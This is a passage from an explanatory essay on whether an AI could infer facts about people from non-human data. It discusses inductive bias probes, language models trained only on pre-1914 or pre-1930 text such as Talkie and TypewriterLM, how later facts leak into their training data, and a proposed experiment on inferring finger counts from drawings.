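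*From Kepler to Newton* distinguishes two ways to predict an orbit. Johannes Kepler found that planets follow ellipses, so you can fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue along it. Isaac Newton explained why the paths have that shape, so you can also calculate the force on the planet now and work out where it will go next. Both methods can predict equally well on planets like those in the training data, so a network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. For example, a network given only the last few moments of the path would have trouble fitting an ellipse, which might make it more likely to learn the second method.

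The choice matters when the question changes. You can use Newton's law, but not Kepler's ellipses, to calculate how fast an apple falls. More generally, Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on inductive bias probes also did better when they learned new tasks that depended on the same underlying rules.

Likewise, an AI trained on design files could learn to predict the spacing of keys from other drawings without representing the hands that explain it, so accurate predictions about keyboards wouldn't be enough to show that it had learned about fingers. But the networks above were fairly small and trained on one kind of data, so they don't show that a more capable system would also learn only surface patterns. Representing hands would also be more useful to a system if they explained features of keyboards, tools and door handles, because one idea could then replace many separate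 patterns.

### Language models that stop at a date

Historians and social scientists have started to train language models only on text from before a certain year. Because the training data excludes everything that happened later, researchers can use these models to test whether an AI can infer facts about people that it wasn't trained on.

The simplest alternative is to tell a modern model to pretend that it is 1914. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that this produces convincing results. Depending on the model, up to 20 percent of the answers contained disclaimers, such as a remark that the speaker was not familiar with something as of 1914. Extra training on old texts helped, but readers could still tell the output from genuine writing of the period. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore later knowledge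 does not reliably work.

A model trained from scratch on only old text avoids this problem. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* describes GPT-1914, a model trained on books published between 1880 and 1914. It contained no later ideas, but it was small and wrote less fluently and coherently than authors of the time. Talkie, one of the largest models of this kind, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930, including newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

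Modern facts can get past even a strict date limit. Almost all text from before 1930 exists on paper, so somebody has to scan it and convert the images into text. *Time Machine Experiments* explains that Talkie's developers did this with older software that only recognises letters, because the best modern software relies on AI models trained on recent text, which can insert modern facts where the print is hard to read.

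*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested a model called TypewriterLM and several similar ones on 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. One test used questions about the events, and the other measured how well the models predicted descriptions of them, using log loss divided by text length. The loss began to rise around each model's cutoff date and stayed higher for later events. A comparison model trained on modern text did not show this pattern, as expected if its training data covered most of the events.

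This fits the view that many historical events are contingent facts that a learner can't work out in advance, even from a large library about the people involved. But the higher loss isn't an exact measure of how unpredictable history is, because later descriptions also contain new words and a different style, and a better model might have had a lower loss. The selection also favoured events covered by a modern AI model's knowledge, because the researchers used such a model to choose the events and score the answers.

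The test was not designed to look for successful inference either. If a model trained on text from before 1914 correctly described something from 1950, the researchers would count it as a leak of later text into the training data. That is usually the best explanation, but a model that had worked out the answer could give the same description. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare the model's answers with what a well-informed person of the period could have predicted.

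Few correct answers about later events can also be misleading. *A Language Model from 1913* points out that the test only works for a model that can recall events from before its cutoff. A model that knows almost no history will look free of leaks. A weak AI's ignorance of people would be misleading for the same reason.

The training texts also differ from technical data in a more basic way, because people wrote every page that TypewriterLM and Talkie learned from, and many of those pages are about people. A model trained on them might correctly predict that people in 1950 would still quarrel over borders and name their children after relatives. This would be a real inference from old data to new facts, but it would depend on detailed knowledge of people that an AI trained only on circuit diagrams wouldn't have.

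### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to train a capable AI without any human data and then examine what it has inferred about people, but nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The Columbia program and the planetary network were narrow systems that learned from physical data, and researchers tested them only on physics. AlphaZero became extremely good at Go without seeing a human game, but its training contained little information about its makers. The systems that have answered questions about people, such as GPT-3.5 and o3, had already learned from enormous amounts of human data.

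One difficulty is that an AI that has never seen a human language can't understand the question. Researchers could get around this by measuring log loss instead. After training the AI on mechanical drawings with all the hands removed, they could show it three-dimensional models of hands with three to eight fingers and see which gives the lowest loss, meaning the AI assigns it the highest probability.

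An AI that knew nothing would prefer five fingers about one time in six, so the researchers would also have to train a second copy without any keyboards, gloves, tools or other objects shaped to fit a hand. If only the first copy preferred five, and repeated training runs gave the same result, that would be good evidence that the AI had inferred the number from the objects. If neither copy preferred five, the researchers would have to find out whether the drawings contained too little evidence or the AI was too weak to use it.
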